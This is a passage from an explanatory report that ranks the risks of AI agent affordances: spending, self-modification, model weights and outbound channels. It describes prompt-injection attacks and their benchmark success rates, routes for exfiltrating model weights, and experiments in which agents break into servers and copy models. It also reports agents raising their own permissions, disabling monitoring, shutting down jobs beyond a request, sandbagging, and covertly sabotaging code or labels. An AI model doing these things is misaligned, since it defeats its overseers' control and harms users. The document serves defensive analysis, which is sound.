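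The company's chance of recovering the money depends on how the agent paid. A cardholder can dispute a charge, but nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer unless the recipient cooperates. Stein notes in *How are AI agents used?* (2026) that criminals have manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. He surveyed 177,436 publicly available agent tools and found that those that change something outside the agent grew from 27% of usage in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of these tools serve medium-stakes work such as editing files, but he singles out financial transactions as a fast-growing area with potentially high stakes.

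The indirect risk is that money can buy other affordances. For a few dollars, an agent could rent a server with an open internet connection and no logs the company can see. It could also open accounts with services the company has never reviewed. Lowering the allowance from $500 to $100 would cut the maximum direct loss by 80% but leave this risk almost unchanged, because $100 is still enough to rent the server.

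The size of the allowance matters more when the harm needs a lot of computing power. Running a model with a trillion parameters might take sixteen graphics processors. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour each, they would cost $40 an hour, so $500 would pay for twelve and a half hours. Where the harm needs only a small server, the company has to limit what the agent may buy. It could let the operations agent add capacity only inside the company's own cloud account, where every new machine comes with the company's network rules and logging.

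Payment companies have started to build limits for agents, the simplest of which is a prepaid balance. According to VentureBeat, the startup Skyfire lets users load an account for an agent and set a spending limit on it. The balance caps the loss no matter what the agent buys, but it can't show whether the user wanted the purchase.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, tries to supply that evidence. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000, and who won't be present when they go on sale. The purchase would go roughly as follows:

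1. The agent repeats what it thinks the user wants, and the user approves this on a screen that no language model controls.
2. The user's approval produces a signed digital document, called an open mandate. It contains the conditions, such as a budget and the permitted payment methods, and it names the agent's cryptographic key so that no other agent can use it.
3. When the tickets go on sale, the agent assembles the purchase and signs a closed mandate for that exact order.
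4. The merchant checks the order against the user's conditions, and the provider of the payment credential checks the payment.

AP2's technical specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the agent as a potential attacker. It requires the checks to run in deterministic code, which gives the same output for the same input, so an agent can't use persuasion to get past them. It also recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows. A merchant that is unsure what the user wants can ask the user to confirm, and the card issuer can require further proof of identity.

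These limits work much better for prices than for preferences, because every condition in a mandate needs a defined method for checking it. Software can easily compare a total with $1,000, but checking "near the stage" requires reliable seating data, and "a good deal" may have no workable test. The agent has to judge whatever the software can't check.

The specification doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants. If an outsider has planted a false preference in the agent's memory, the agent may propose a mandate that reflects it, and the user has to notice the error before approving. The specification also doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another or how disputes are settled, although the signed documents can serve as evidence in a dispute.

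The AP2 specification relies on the shopping agent to follow one rule itself. To prevent several purchases on a single approval, the agent must not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one. If someone has compromised the agent, the provider of the payment credential would presumably have to detect the reuse.

The protocol also covers only the purchase. If an agent orders a $20 server within budget from an approved seller, the order passes every check, whatever the agent later does with it. AP2 can therefore reduce direct losses considerably, but it leaves most of the indirect risk to other controls.

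### Self-modification

The operations agent's specification allows it to edit "its own configuration", which could mean anything from just its notes to the rules that restrict it.

| What the agent can edit | What this changes | What still limits the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | The information that later sessions start with | All its permissions |
| Prompts and instruction files | What the model is told to do and avoid | Limits that software enforces |
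| Tools | The actions available to it, and the code that runs when it takes them | Limits on the account and network that the tools use |
| Scaffolding code | When the agent stops, what it logs and whether it asks for approval | Limits enforced outside the agent's own program |
| Permissions and security settings | Which restrictions apply at all | Only limits kept where the agent cannot write |

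The first two grades affect what the model tries to do. An agent that rewrites its instructions may drop a warning about deleting data, but it still can't delete a database unless its account has permission. The company can easily undo such edits if it keeps earlier versions of the files.

Letting an agent edit its tools is more serious because the new code runs with the agent's access. An agent that installs its own tools must also judge whether they are safe, and models often do this badly. In *AgentCanary*, Li and colleagues also gave agents useful-looking skills that contained malicious functions, in 110 tasks based on real malicious skills. Kimi-K2.5 produced unsafe outcomes in 29.4% of cases with the original versions. The rate rose to 82.4% when the researchers moved the harmful actions from the readable description into the scripts. The agents received these skills ready-made, so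 the test measures how well they vet tools, not how often they would install bad ones.

AI agents already help build many of the tools that agents use. Stein detected AI assistance in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. Most of this assistance is presumably ordinary programming under human direction, but it makes careful human review of every tool less likely.

An agent that can change its own permissions can undo its other restrictions. Many of these restrictions are entries in a file that the scaffolding reads, such as a line that blocks the web reader, requires approval before a deployment, or sets the spending limit. If the agent can write to that file, it can change any of these entries, and the software will enforce the new ones. It can also raise its own autonomy level, since a coding agent's settings determine how far it may proceed without asking. Stein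 mentions Claude Code's settings file and its mode for skipping permission prompts as examples.

The formula from the first section can illustrate this with invented figures. An agent with access to both tickets and the web carried an expected loss of $12,000 a year from theft of customer details. Suppose the company blocks web access with a line in the configuration file, leaving no other outbound channel. If the agent cannot edit the file, the expected loss falls to zero. If it can, and a quarter of the attackers who would have succeeded without the block get it to remove the line, the expected loss is $3,000 a year. The ability to edit the file therefore contributes $3,000 a year to the risk, even though editing it does not itself expose customer details.

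Self-modification contributes more to risk when the file that the agent can edit controls more. The contribution is small if the file sets only colours and a time zone, and very large if it contains all the agent's restrictions. A company that ranks self-modification should therefore first list the restrictions that the agent could change.

Even without an attack, an agent that keeps running into "permission denied" may loosen a setting to finish its work. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, models chose more powerful tools after temporary errors that extra privilege couldn't fix, and an agent might change a settings file for the same reason. GovTech lists an agent's escalation of its own privileges as a risk of letting it manage systems. *AgentCanary*'s list of harms includes altered configuration files and disabled monitoring, and some of its planted memories contained instructions to turn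 off security plugins. An agent that followed those instructions would expose everything the plugins were protecting.

The company can restore a settings file in seconds, but it can't recover whatever the agent destroyed or sent out in the meantime. If the agent turned off logging, the company may not even know what happened.

Ambient authority may also include self-modification, if the account the shell runs under can write to the agent's settings file. The remedy is to keep the file under a different account and let the agent propose changes that a person applies. Limits outside the agent's machine are safer. A firewall can restrict which network destinations the agent reaches, the cloud provider can cap spending, and the deployment pipeline can require a second person's approval. These limits only help if the agent has no credentials for administering the firewall, the cloud account or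 the pipeline.

Preventing an agent from changing its own permissions usually makes it only slightly less useful. The operations agent may need to adjust a time limit or repair a broken tool, but fixing a customer's fault should rarely require it to change what it is allowed to do.

### Model weights

Most deployed agents cannot reach their own weights. A company that uses a commercial model sends requests to the developer's servers and receives text in return. If a company runs an openly published model on its own machines, the agent may be able to read the weights, but anyone can already download them, so theft adds little risk unless the company has trained the model further on private data.

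By contrast, agents inside an AI developer may work on systems that hold unpublished weights when they launch training runs, repair the software that serves a model or move saved versions between machines. Permission to read the weights is separate from permission to use the model. A developer can let an agent start a training run through a service that loads the weights without giving the agent access to them, which removes much of the risk and still allows the work to be done.

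Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring, usage rules or account bans, and can train it further to remove its refusals. A developer can revoke a stolen key but cannot disable a stolen copy of a model, and the thief can make more copies. Because the loss is permanent, weight access belongs near the top of any ranking by severity for agents that have it, but it contributes nothing to the operations agent's risk.

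Stealing model weights requires read access, an outbound channel and somewhere to store the files. Using the copy also takes a good deal of hardware, which matters most when the model itself is trying to set up a copy elsewhere. The weights of a large model take time to send, which gives the defender an advantage missing from most data theft.

Take a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. Its weights occupy 10¹² bytes, or one terabyte (TB). Network speeds are in bits per second, and a byte has eight bits, so the transfer time is

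8 × 10¹² bits ÷ speed in bits per second.

The transfer takes 8,000 seconds (about 2.2 hours) at 1 gigabit per second and 800,000 seconds (about 9.3 days) at 10 megabits per second.

| Outbound speed | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days |
| 3 Mbit/s | 31 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days |

At the top speed, a thief could finish overnight, before anyone has looked at an alert. At a limit of 10 Mbit/s, the security team has more than a week to notice a steady, unexplained flow of data and cut it off. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's report on the safeguards it introduced with Claude Opus 4, describes this kind of limit. Anthropic restricts the rate at which data can leave the environments that hold its model weights, so that their size makes them slow to steal, and blocks suspicious traffic. It called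 these controls preliminary and expected the limits to become low enough over time to make an undetected theft very difficult.

Limiting connection speed doesn't protect small amounts of sensitive data. At 10 Mbit/s, an agent could send out ten megabytes of customer details in eight seconds and a password almost instantly. The operations agent's most valuable data is small, so a list of permitted destinations protects it far better than a speed limit.

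A developer can't lower the limit indefinitely, because the model's answers are outgoing traffic too. Suppose a service produces 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, at about four bytes each. That is 3.2 Mbit/s of legitimate traffic, so a 3 Mbit/s limit would be too low. A patient thief might try to hide the weights among the answers, so the developer also has to check that the amount of data leaving matches the amount of text that users requested.

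Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter would halve every transfer time in the table, usually with some loss of quality. A thief could also send parts of the file over several connections at once, so the limit has to apply to the combined traffic. The limit wouldn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building. An agent with permission to change the network rules could raise the limit before starting the transfer, so any developer that lets an agent read weights should make sure the agent can't change those rules.

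## Combinations that let an outsider steal data

An outsider can steal data through an AI agent only if the agent has three affordances at once: it can receive the outsider's instructions, read the data, and send the data out. Developers can use either of two short rules based on this observation to spot a dangerous combination, but neither rule ranks the affordances within it.

### The lethal trifecta

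The first rule comes from the programmer who coined the term prompt injection. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all three of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data to the attacker.

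One of his examples is an assistant with access to its user's email. An attacker sends the user a message asking the assistant to forward password-reset emails to the attacker and then delete them. If the assistant can't send anything out, it may still obey, but the reset emails never reach the attacker. If it reads mail only from people the user trusts, it probably never sees the request. If it can't open the user's private mail, it has no reset emails to forward.

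A single tool can supply all three elements, so counting tools won't reveal the problem. Willison describes an attack on GitHub's MCP server. The server could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private data.

Untrusted content is on the list because the attacker uses prompt injection. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) considers a different cause, a model with a hidden malicious behaviour, and gives five conditions for a leak: a secret, a trigger that activates the behaviour, authority to act, a permitted outbound path, and an adversary who can receive the result. Removing any one of them stops the leak, but the trigger could be in ordinary input from a trusted user. A company that also worries about compromised models or dishonest users therefore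 gets more protection from restricting private data or outbound channels than from restricting what the agent reads.

Willison lists more than a dozen products that researchers had attacked this way by June 2025, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack and ChatGPT. The vendors fixed almost all of these promptly, usually by closing the outbound route. That choice makes sense, because an assistant is of little use if it can't read its user's documents or anything from outside. But when a user combines tools from several vendors, nobody closes the routes for them.

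New products have had the same flaw. In a late-2025 case that Willison recorded, the security firm PromptArmor hid instructions in one-pixel type on a web page that looked like a programming guide. The agent in Google's Antigravity coding tool read the page, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and sent them out through a second agent that controlled a browser.

### The Agents Rule of Two

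The trifecta covers only theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, widens it to other harms from prompt injection by changing the second and third elements. Its three properties are:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** the agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change state or communicate externally.

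Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, for instance by deleting a file, making a payment or deploying code. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in a session, which begins with a fresh context. An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously and requires human approval or another reliable check.

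Meta gives an example of each permitted pair.

| Properties | Example | Limits on the third property |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A travel assistant that searches the web and holds the user's details | The user confirms every booking or payment, and the agent can't open web addresses it has made up |
| A and C | A research assistant that browses freely and fills in forms | The browser runs in a sandbox with no logged-in sessions, and the agent gets little private information |
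| B and C | A coding agent that changes production systems | A filter admits only text from trusted authors |

In practice, the third property is often limited rather than absent. The travel assistant can still make bookings, for example, once the user agrees.

The operations agent breaks Meta's rule. Its tickets contain text from strangers (A) and customer details (B), and it can deploy to production without sign-off (B and C). Removing all private data from everything the agent can reach would satisfy Willison's rule, because there would be nothing left to steal. The agent would still break Meta's rule, because production is a sensitive system and a planted instruction could cause an outage.

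Counting properties by session is a problem for agents that keep notes between sessions. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security researcher's comments on Meta's post, raises the question of whether "change state" includes the agent's internal state. If it doesn't, an instruction planted in a session limited to A and B could pass through the notes into a later session with B and C. It seems safer to treat notes from any session that read outside text as untrustworthy input.

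Meta also allows an agent to switch pairs partway through a session. It might start with A and C, browsing the internet, and then gain access to internal systems after its external communication has been permanently turned off. The planted text may still be in its context, so although the switch prevents theft, the developer would also have to stop the agent from changing anything in the internal systems to prevent damage.

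### Harm without private data

Willison liked the rule, especially its addition of changing state, because his own trifecta covers only theft. But Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrustworthy inputs and changing state "safe", although that pair can do harm without any private data. He added that an exception for the pair would undermine the rule's simplicity.

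An agent that reads public comments and can post from a company's social media account may have no access to secrets, but a planted comment could still lead it to announce a false product recall.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B can freely write to and communicate with other systems, but only those that don't matter to its user's security, as in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the diagram's label from "safe" to "lower risk".

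The reply largely answers the objection, since the company's social media account would count as a sensitive system. However, most of the difficulty now lies in judging whether B applies. A developer has to decide which systems are sensitive before counting an agent's properties, and two developers could reasonably disagree about the same agent.

The rule also leaves out harm to other people. Meta's research assistant can send many requests to arbitrary websites. An attacker who hijacked it could fill strangers' contact forms with spam without affecting anything its user cares about. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not sufficiently protect against spam, agent mistakes or excessive privileges.

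### How often prompt injection succeeds

Both rules assume that an agent may follow a planted instruction. If models could reliably ignore such instructions, an agent could have all three elements and still be safe from prompt injection.

When Meta published its rule, the strongest evidence for this assumption was a paper released three weeks earlier, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). It tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users persuade a model to break its own rules. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but often by testing against fixed collections of known attacks. The paper instead used attackers that adapt. In the automated versions, a program proposes an attack and revises it based on the defended system's response.

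| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text so that the model pays more attention to it | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to screen text | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless request and looks for repeated actions | 0% | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

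Human attackers in an online competition did even better than the automated search. Together, the more than 500 participants succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of a subset where both were tried.

These figures show what a persistent attacker with feedback can eventually achieve, not how many real attacks succeed. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. Willison reviewed the paper alongside Meta's post and thought the paper made a strong case for the Rule of Two.

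Tests of newer models give much lower rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. An attack normally counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

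Across all models, 8,648 attacks succeeded. That is 3.2% of the 271,588 attempts, which include practice runs that participants never submitted for judging, but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. Participants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages that a real outsider might lack, but they had only one turn to influence the agent.

Every model was vulnerable to some attacks, even Claude Opus 4.5, which failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successful attacks on each model kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. One family of near-identical attacks, which told the agent it was in a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that developers need defences in the surrounding system as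 well as better-trained models.

The most impressive results since then are for Claude Opus 5. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, which measures the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
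| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | Not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | 20.0% |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in a separate test of browser agents covering 129 scenarios. In May 2026, by contrast, attackers hijacked an Opus 4.8 browser agent about 31% of the time before safeguards engaged, according to VentureBeat.

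These results warrant caution. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real ones, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%. The result also applies only to Anthropic's own software, and another company's agent built on the same model may do worse. The Gray Swan benchmark draws on 1,130 attack patterns, according to TechFeed. Attacks collected in advance can't adapt to a new model, the weakness that Nasr and colleagues found in earlier tests.

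Attack success rates also vary widely between tests. In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks through tools and outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time, compared with about 0.05% for direct attacks in chat, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering several model families, found an average attack success rate of 19.6% against agents without added defences when a language model judged the outcomes, and 15.4% when a simpler automated check did.

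Success also depends on what the attacker wants. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested attacks that hide instructions in technical documents. Against Claude Sonnet 5, they succeeded 10.7% of the time on average but only 2% of the time when the aim was to steal data. For the much older GPT-4o, the figures were 55.8% and 40%.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single very strong attack succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time. At least one attack succeeded 33.6% of the time when the attacker had ten attempts, and 63% of the time with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred would succeed more than 99% of the time. The model apparently resists almost every attack in some scenarios and fails quickly in others, so a company can't use the single-attempt rate to calculate its long-run risk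 from a persistent attacker.

The 2026 results weaken the case for applying the Rule of Two to every agent. A company could reasonably let an agent have all three properties if it uses one of the most resistant models and the theft of its data would be only mildly embarrassing. The case for the rule remains strong where a theft would be serious. Anyone can file a support ticket, and at a success rate of 0.2% per attempt, a thousand malicious tickets would produce two successes on average. Switching to a cheaper model could also raise that rate tenfold, even if the agent's permissions stayed the same.

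Models that resist prompt injection better barely change how affordances rank by their contribution to data theft. If injections succeed 90% less often, the expected loss from the theft they cause falls by about 90%, and so does each affordance's contribution to that loss. But harm from the agent's own mistakes doesn't fall as a result, so affordances that matter mainly for mistakes may move up an overall ranking.

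### A worked example with two outbound channels

Many agents have more than one way to send data out. Take an invented agent with four affordances, each of which does only one job:

- **P** reads a database of private customer details.
- **U** reads untrusted messages from the public.
- **E1** sends email to outside addresses.
- **E2** uploads files to outside addresses.

Theft requires P, U and at least one of E1 and E2. Let v(S) be 1 if a set of affordances S permits theft and 0 otherwise. Three ways of measuring each affordance's contribution give very different results.

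| Affordance | Added to an empty set | Removed from the full set | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 5/12 |
| U | 0 | 1 | 5/12 |
| E1 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 |
| E2 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 |
| Total | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The first column is all zeros because no single affordance permits the theft. In the second column, removing P or U ends the theft, but removing only E1 or only E2 does not, because the other is still available.

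An affordance's Shapley value is its average contribution to v over all orders of adding the affordances. Four affordances have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, and in each order exactly one affordance makes the theft possible, raising v from 0 to 1. E1 does so only if P and U are already there and E2 is not. That happens in two orders, P-U-E1-E2 and U-P-E1-E2, so E1's value is 2/24, or 1/12. E2 has the same value.

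Adding P makes theft possible in 10 of the 24 orders: the six where it comes last and the four where it comes third, after U and one of the channels. Its Shapley value is therefore 10/24, or 5/12, and so is U's. If the expected loss from theft is $12,000 a year, the Shapley values assign $5,000 each to P and U and $1,000 to each channel.

Economists would call P and U complements, because each adds more risk when the other is present. E1 and E2 are substitutes, because each adds less when the other is present. To check any pair *i* and *j*, given a set S of other affordances, calculate

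v(S with both) − v(S with *i* only) − v(S with *j* only) + v(S).

Two affordances are complements if the result is positive and substitutes if it is negative. For P and U, with E1 already present, the result is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. For E1 and E2, with P and U already present, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

If two channels can each carry the data out, closing one does not stop an attacker who can find and use the other. It may stop careless attackers for a while, since a prewritten attack that mentions only email would fail once the company blocked email. It may also help if the remaining channel is slow or closely monitored. However, it seems unwise to count on much benefit against attackers who adapt.

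### What each measure is good for

Adding an affordance to an empty set shows whether it is dangerous by itself. A company does roughly the same thing when it approves each tool without considering the others. All four affordances would pass such a review, but an agent with all four could leak the company's customer database.

Removing one affordance from the full set shows what the next restriction would achieve on the current agent, which is usually what an operator wants to know. The operator should also test removing affordances in groups, because removing E1 or E2 alone leaves v at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. The smallest sets whose removal stops the theft are P alone, U alone, and E1 with E2. The operator can then compare how much useful work it would lose by removing each set.

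The Shapley value is useful for dividing a fixed total, such as the cost of securing tools that several teams own. It can also help a platform designer who doesn't yet know which tools users will combine. But it is misleading here as a guide to what to restrict. E1's value of 1/12 makes it look as if closing E1 alone would help a little, when it wouldn't help at all. The two channels' combined value of 1/6 badly understates the benefit of closing both.

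The Shapley value also depends on how finely the auditor divides the list. If "outbound access" is a single entry, it gets 1/3, the same as P and U. With *k* interchangeable channels listed separately, their combined share is

2 ÷ ((*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)).

Ten channels together have a Shapley value of only 1/66, or about 1.5%, although closing all ten would end the theft completely. An auditor who uses Shapley values should therefore group substitutes into one entry before ranking.

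Finding all the substitutes is harder than calculating with them. Willison points out that even a tool that only loads an image or provides a link for the user to click can pass data out. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a search tool doing the same, with the stolen data encoded in a search request, where typical user interfaces don't show it. The paper argues that a list of permitted sites is impractical for tools that have to search widely, but a list is more practical for an agent that needs only a few documentation sites.

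Chen and colleagues found that a single agent skill may leak credentials through several channels at once. Of the 520 leaking skills in their sample, 394 printed secrets in their output, 97 left them in files, and 68 sent them to an attacker.

The operations agent can send data out through its web reader, its deployments and perhaps its shell, so closing the web reader alone would not stop a determined outsider from stealing customer details. The company could instead strip those details from the tickets before the agent reads them, and the agent could still do most of its work. But if the shell can read the customer database, the agent could still get the details there, so the company would have to block its access to both copies.

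## Combinations that enable self-copying, sabotage and misuse

An outsider who wants to steal data through an agent has to get the agent to read text they supply. Self-copying, sabotage and misuse don't require this, because the model itself or its user can start them.

We can compare these harms by listing the routes to each one. A route is a set of affordances that is enough to make the harm possible. An affordance is required if every route includes it, helpful if it opens some routes or makes them easier, and irrelevant if it does neither. In the earlier example with two outbound channels, private data and untrusted messages were required, while each channel was only helpful. Nobody can list every route, so "required" can only mean that there is no known or obvious route without the affordance.

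### Self-copying

An agent copies itself when it sets up a second working instance of its model. This is dangerous when the copy is on a machine that the operator doesn't control, because the copy can keep running after the operator switches off the original.

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills that self-copying requires. It divides the process into four stages. The last column below is an inference about which affordances could serve each stage.

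| Stage | What the agent needs | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | A copy of the model that it can read | Access to its own weights, or a public download if the developer has published them |
| Obtaining computing power and money | A machine with suitable graphics processors | Spending authority, credentials for a cloud account, or a break-in |
| Installing a copy | A connection to the new machine and a way to run commands there | Internet access and code execution |
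| Keeping it running | Rent, or lasting access to the machine | More money, credentials that still work, saved notes |

Every route to self-copying includes model weights, code execution, internet access and at least one source of computing power. Without weights the agent has nothing to copy, and without a connection and a way to run commands it can't install anything. It could get computing power in three ways, so withholding one of them may not stop it. Even breaking into someone else's computers, one of the three, is no longer purely theoretical, since agents in one of AISI's cyber tests acted against real organisations in 2026 without authorisation.

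Models have improved quickly at the separate steps of self-copying. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60%. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. Models did best at obtaining computing power and money, and worst at installing a copy and keeping it running.

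An agent that scores 60% on separate tasks may complete the whole sequence far less often. If each of the four stages succeeded 60% of the time, independently of the others, the agent would complete all four in about 13% of attempts (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). It would also have to stay undetected throughout. AISI says its tasks are simplified versions of the real actions, and in 2025 it judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

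AISI's blog lists no later post devoted to self-replication, but a May 2026 test by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, combined most of the steps. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shell, automatic approval for every command, and an instruction to break into a named server and install a working model on it. The table gives the share of runs in which three generations of Claude reached each milestone, excluding runs in which the model refused.

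| Model | Controlled the server | Copied the weights | Started the model | Got answers from the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% |

All three models could take over the server almost every time. The improvement was in copying and installing, which AISI had found to be a weak point only months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and produced a working copy in 33% of the rest, or 15% of all runs.

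The experiment supplied several things that an agent would otherwise have to obtain. Claude and GPT-5.4 copied Qwen3.5-122B, an openly published model that the researchers had placed on the starting machine, rather than their own weights, which they can't read. The target server had suitable graphics processors, one easily exploited flaw and no defences, and it held passwords in places where real applications rarely keep them. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers with the right hardware that an agent can reach and break into. A run counted as a success once the copy answered, so the figures give little evidence about whether a copy would last.

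Obtaining the weights isn't an obstacle when the model is openly published. In a separate demonstration, one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B led to a chain of three break-ins. The copy installed in the first break-in carried out the second, and the copy installed in the second carried out the third. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes and crossed three continents. Restricting the original agent after the first copy had started would not have stopped the later break-ins.

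The operations agent can't read its own weights, so it can't copy itself in the strict sense. It could still rent a machine, install an openly published model and pass on its notes and instructions. Air and colleagues put the price of suitable hardware for Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, so the $500 monthly allowance would pay for roughly 10 to 21 days each month. Hardware for Qwen3.5-122B costs $5 to $8 an hour and would use up the allowance in about three or four days.

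Whether this counts as self-copying depends partly on the definition. The new agent would be a different model, but Qwen3.6-27B did match GPT-5.4 in the Palisade test. If the company wants to prevent any unsupervised agent, whichever model it runs on, internet access and sources of computing power matter more, because an agent can start another one without access to its own weights. The agent could also run a second copy of its scaffolding on the same commercial model, although the model's developer could stop that by closing the account.

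There is less evidence on whether agents would try to copy themselves without being told to. AISI had found no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested 21 agents in imitations of real production systems without telling them to replicate, and concluded that the risk was widespread but depended heavily on context. According to Air and colleagues, more than half of the models in that study tried to copy themselves when they controlled a cluster of machines and came under operational pressure. The findings may be compatible, because an agent responsible for an overloaded service has an ordinary reason to start more instances of itself, even without any wish to escape. Agents that manage servers deserve particular attention because their jobs give them both a reason to copy themselves and most of the affordances needed to do it.

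Developers have nevertheless given self-replication less formal weight. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2026 policy no longer includes it among the capabilities that trigger stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category that doesn't delay releases.

### Sabotage

To destroy a system, an agent needs permission to change or delete something that is hard to restore. It can quietly corrupt the system's output without that permission, as long as other people or programs rely on what the agent produces.

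An agent can be destructive without planning to do harm. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, review Anthropic's account of tests on early versions of one of its models. When a user asked the model to end one evaluation job, it shut down others as well. Early versions also searched for credentials and raised their own permissions. Anthropic says nearly all the severe incidents involved versions before the final model, although such behaviour had not completely disappeared.

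An agent doesn't need any particular affordance on the usual list to cause destruction. It can delete files with a shell, delete cloud resources with a credential, or break a live service with a deployment. To find every route, an auditor has to start with whatever the company can't easily replace and check which accounts can change it.

Backups can reduce this risk more than any restriction on the agent can. Suppose, with invented figures, that the operations agent has a 1% chance each year of deleting the customer database.

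| Backup | Loss if the database goes | Contribution of the permission to delete |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | $5,000 a year |
| Nightly, out of the agent's reach | $4,000 | $40 a year |
| Nightly, but the agent can delete it too | $4,000 to $500,000 | $40 to $5,000 a year |

Backups don't protect against corruption that nobody notices, because each new backup will contain it too. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which agents covertly changed code, and others in which they mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next. An agent can mislabel a transcript without a shell, network connection or credentials. If a company uses the labels to choose training data or to decide which cases a person should review, a few wrong labels could matter.

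Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the most detailed public list of ways a model could sabotage an organisation. Its eight pathways concern harms that could contribute to a catastrophe, and most take place inside an AI developer. The access column is inferred from what each pathway involves and is not part of Anthropic's list.

| Pathway | Access that it presupposes |
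|---|---|
| Broad sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) on safety research | An assignment to do the research |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Experiments, data or results that researchers use |
| Code backdoors that help future misaligned models | A way to contribute code to systems that later models will run on |
| Poisoning the training data of future models | A role in writing, choosing or labelling that data |
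| Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation | Its own weights, an outbound connection and outside computing power |
| A lasting rogue deployment inside the developer | Permission to start programs on the developer's machines, and a way to run the model there |
| Sabotage of research at other large AI developers | Deployment at those companies, on work that they trust |
| Sabotage of decisions in major governments | Officials who rely on its analysis or advice |

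Only self-exfiltration needs a connection to the outside world. A rogue internal deployment doesn't even need readable weights if the agent can ask an internal service to run the model, so the developer also has to restrict who can start new instances and for what purpose.

Several pathways need no special technical access. A model that advises officials or reviews safety experiments could do harm through text alone, so an affordance ranking would put it near the bottom. An earlier pilot report by Anthropic (2025) included a ninth pathway, leaks that sabotage the developer. This pathway needs confidential information and an outbound channel, two of the three elements of the lethal trifecta.

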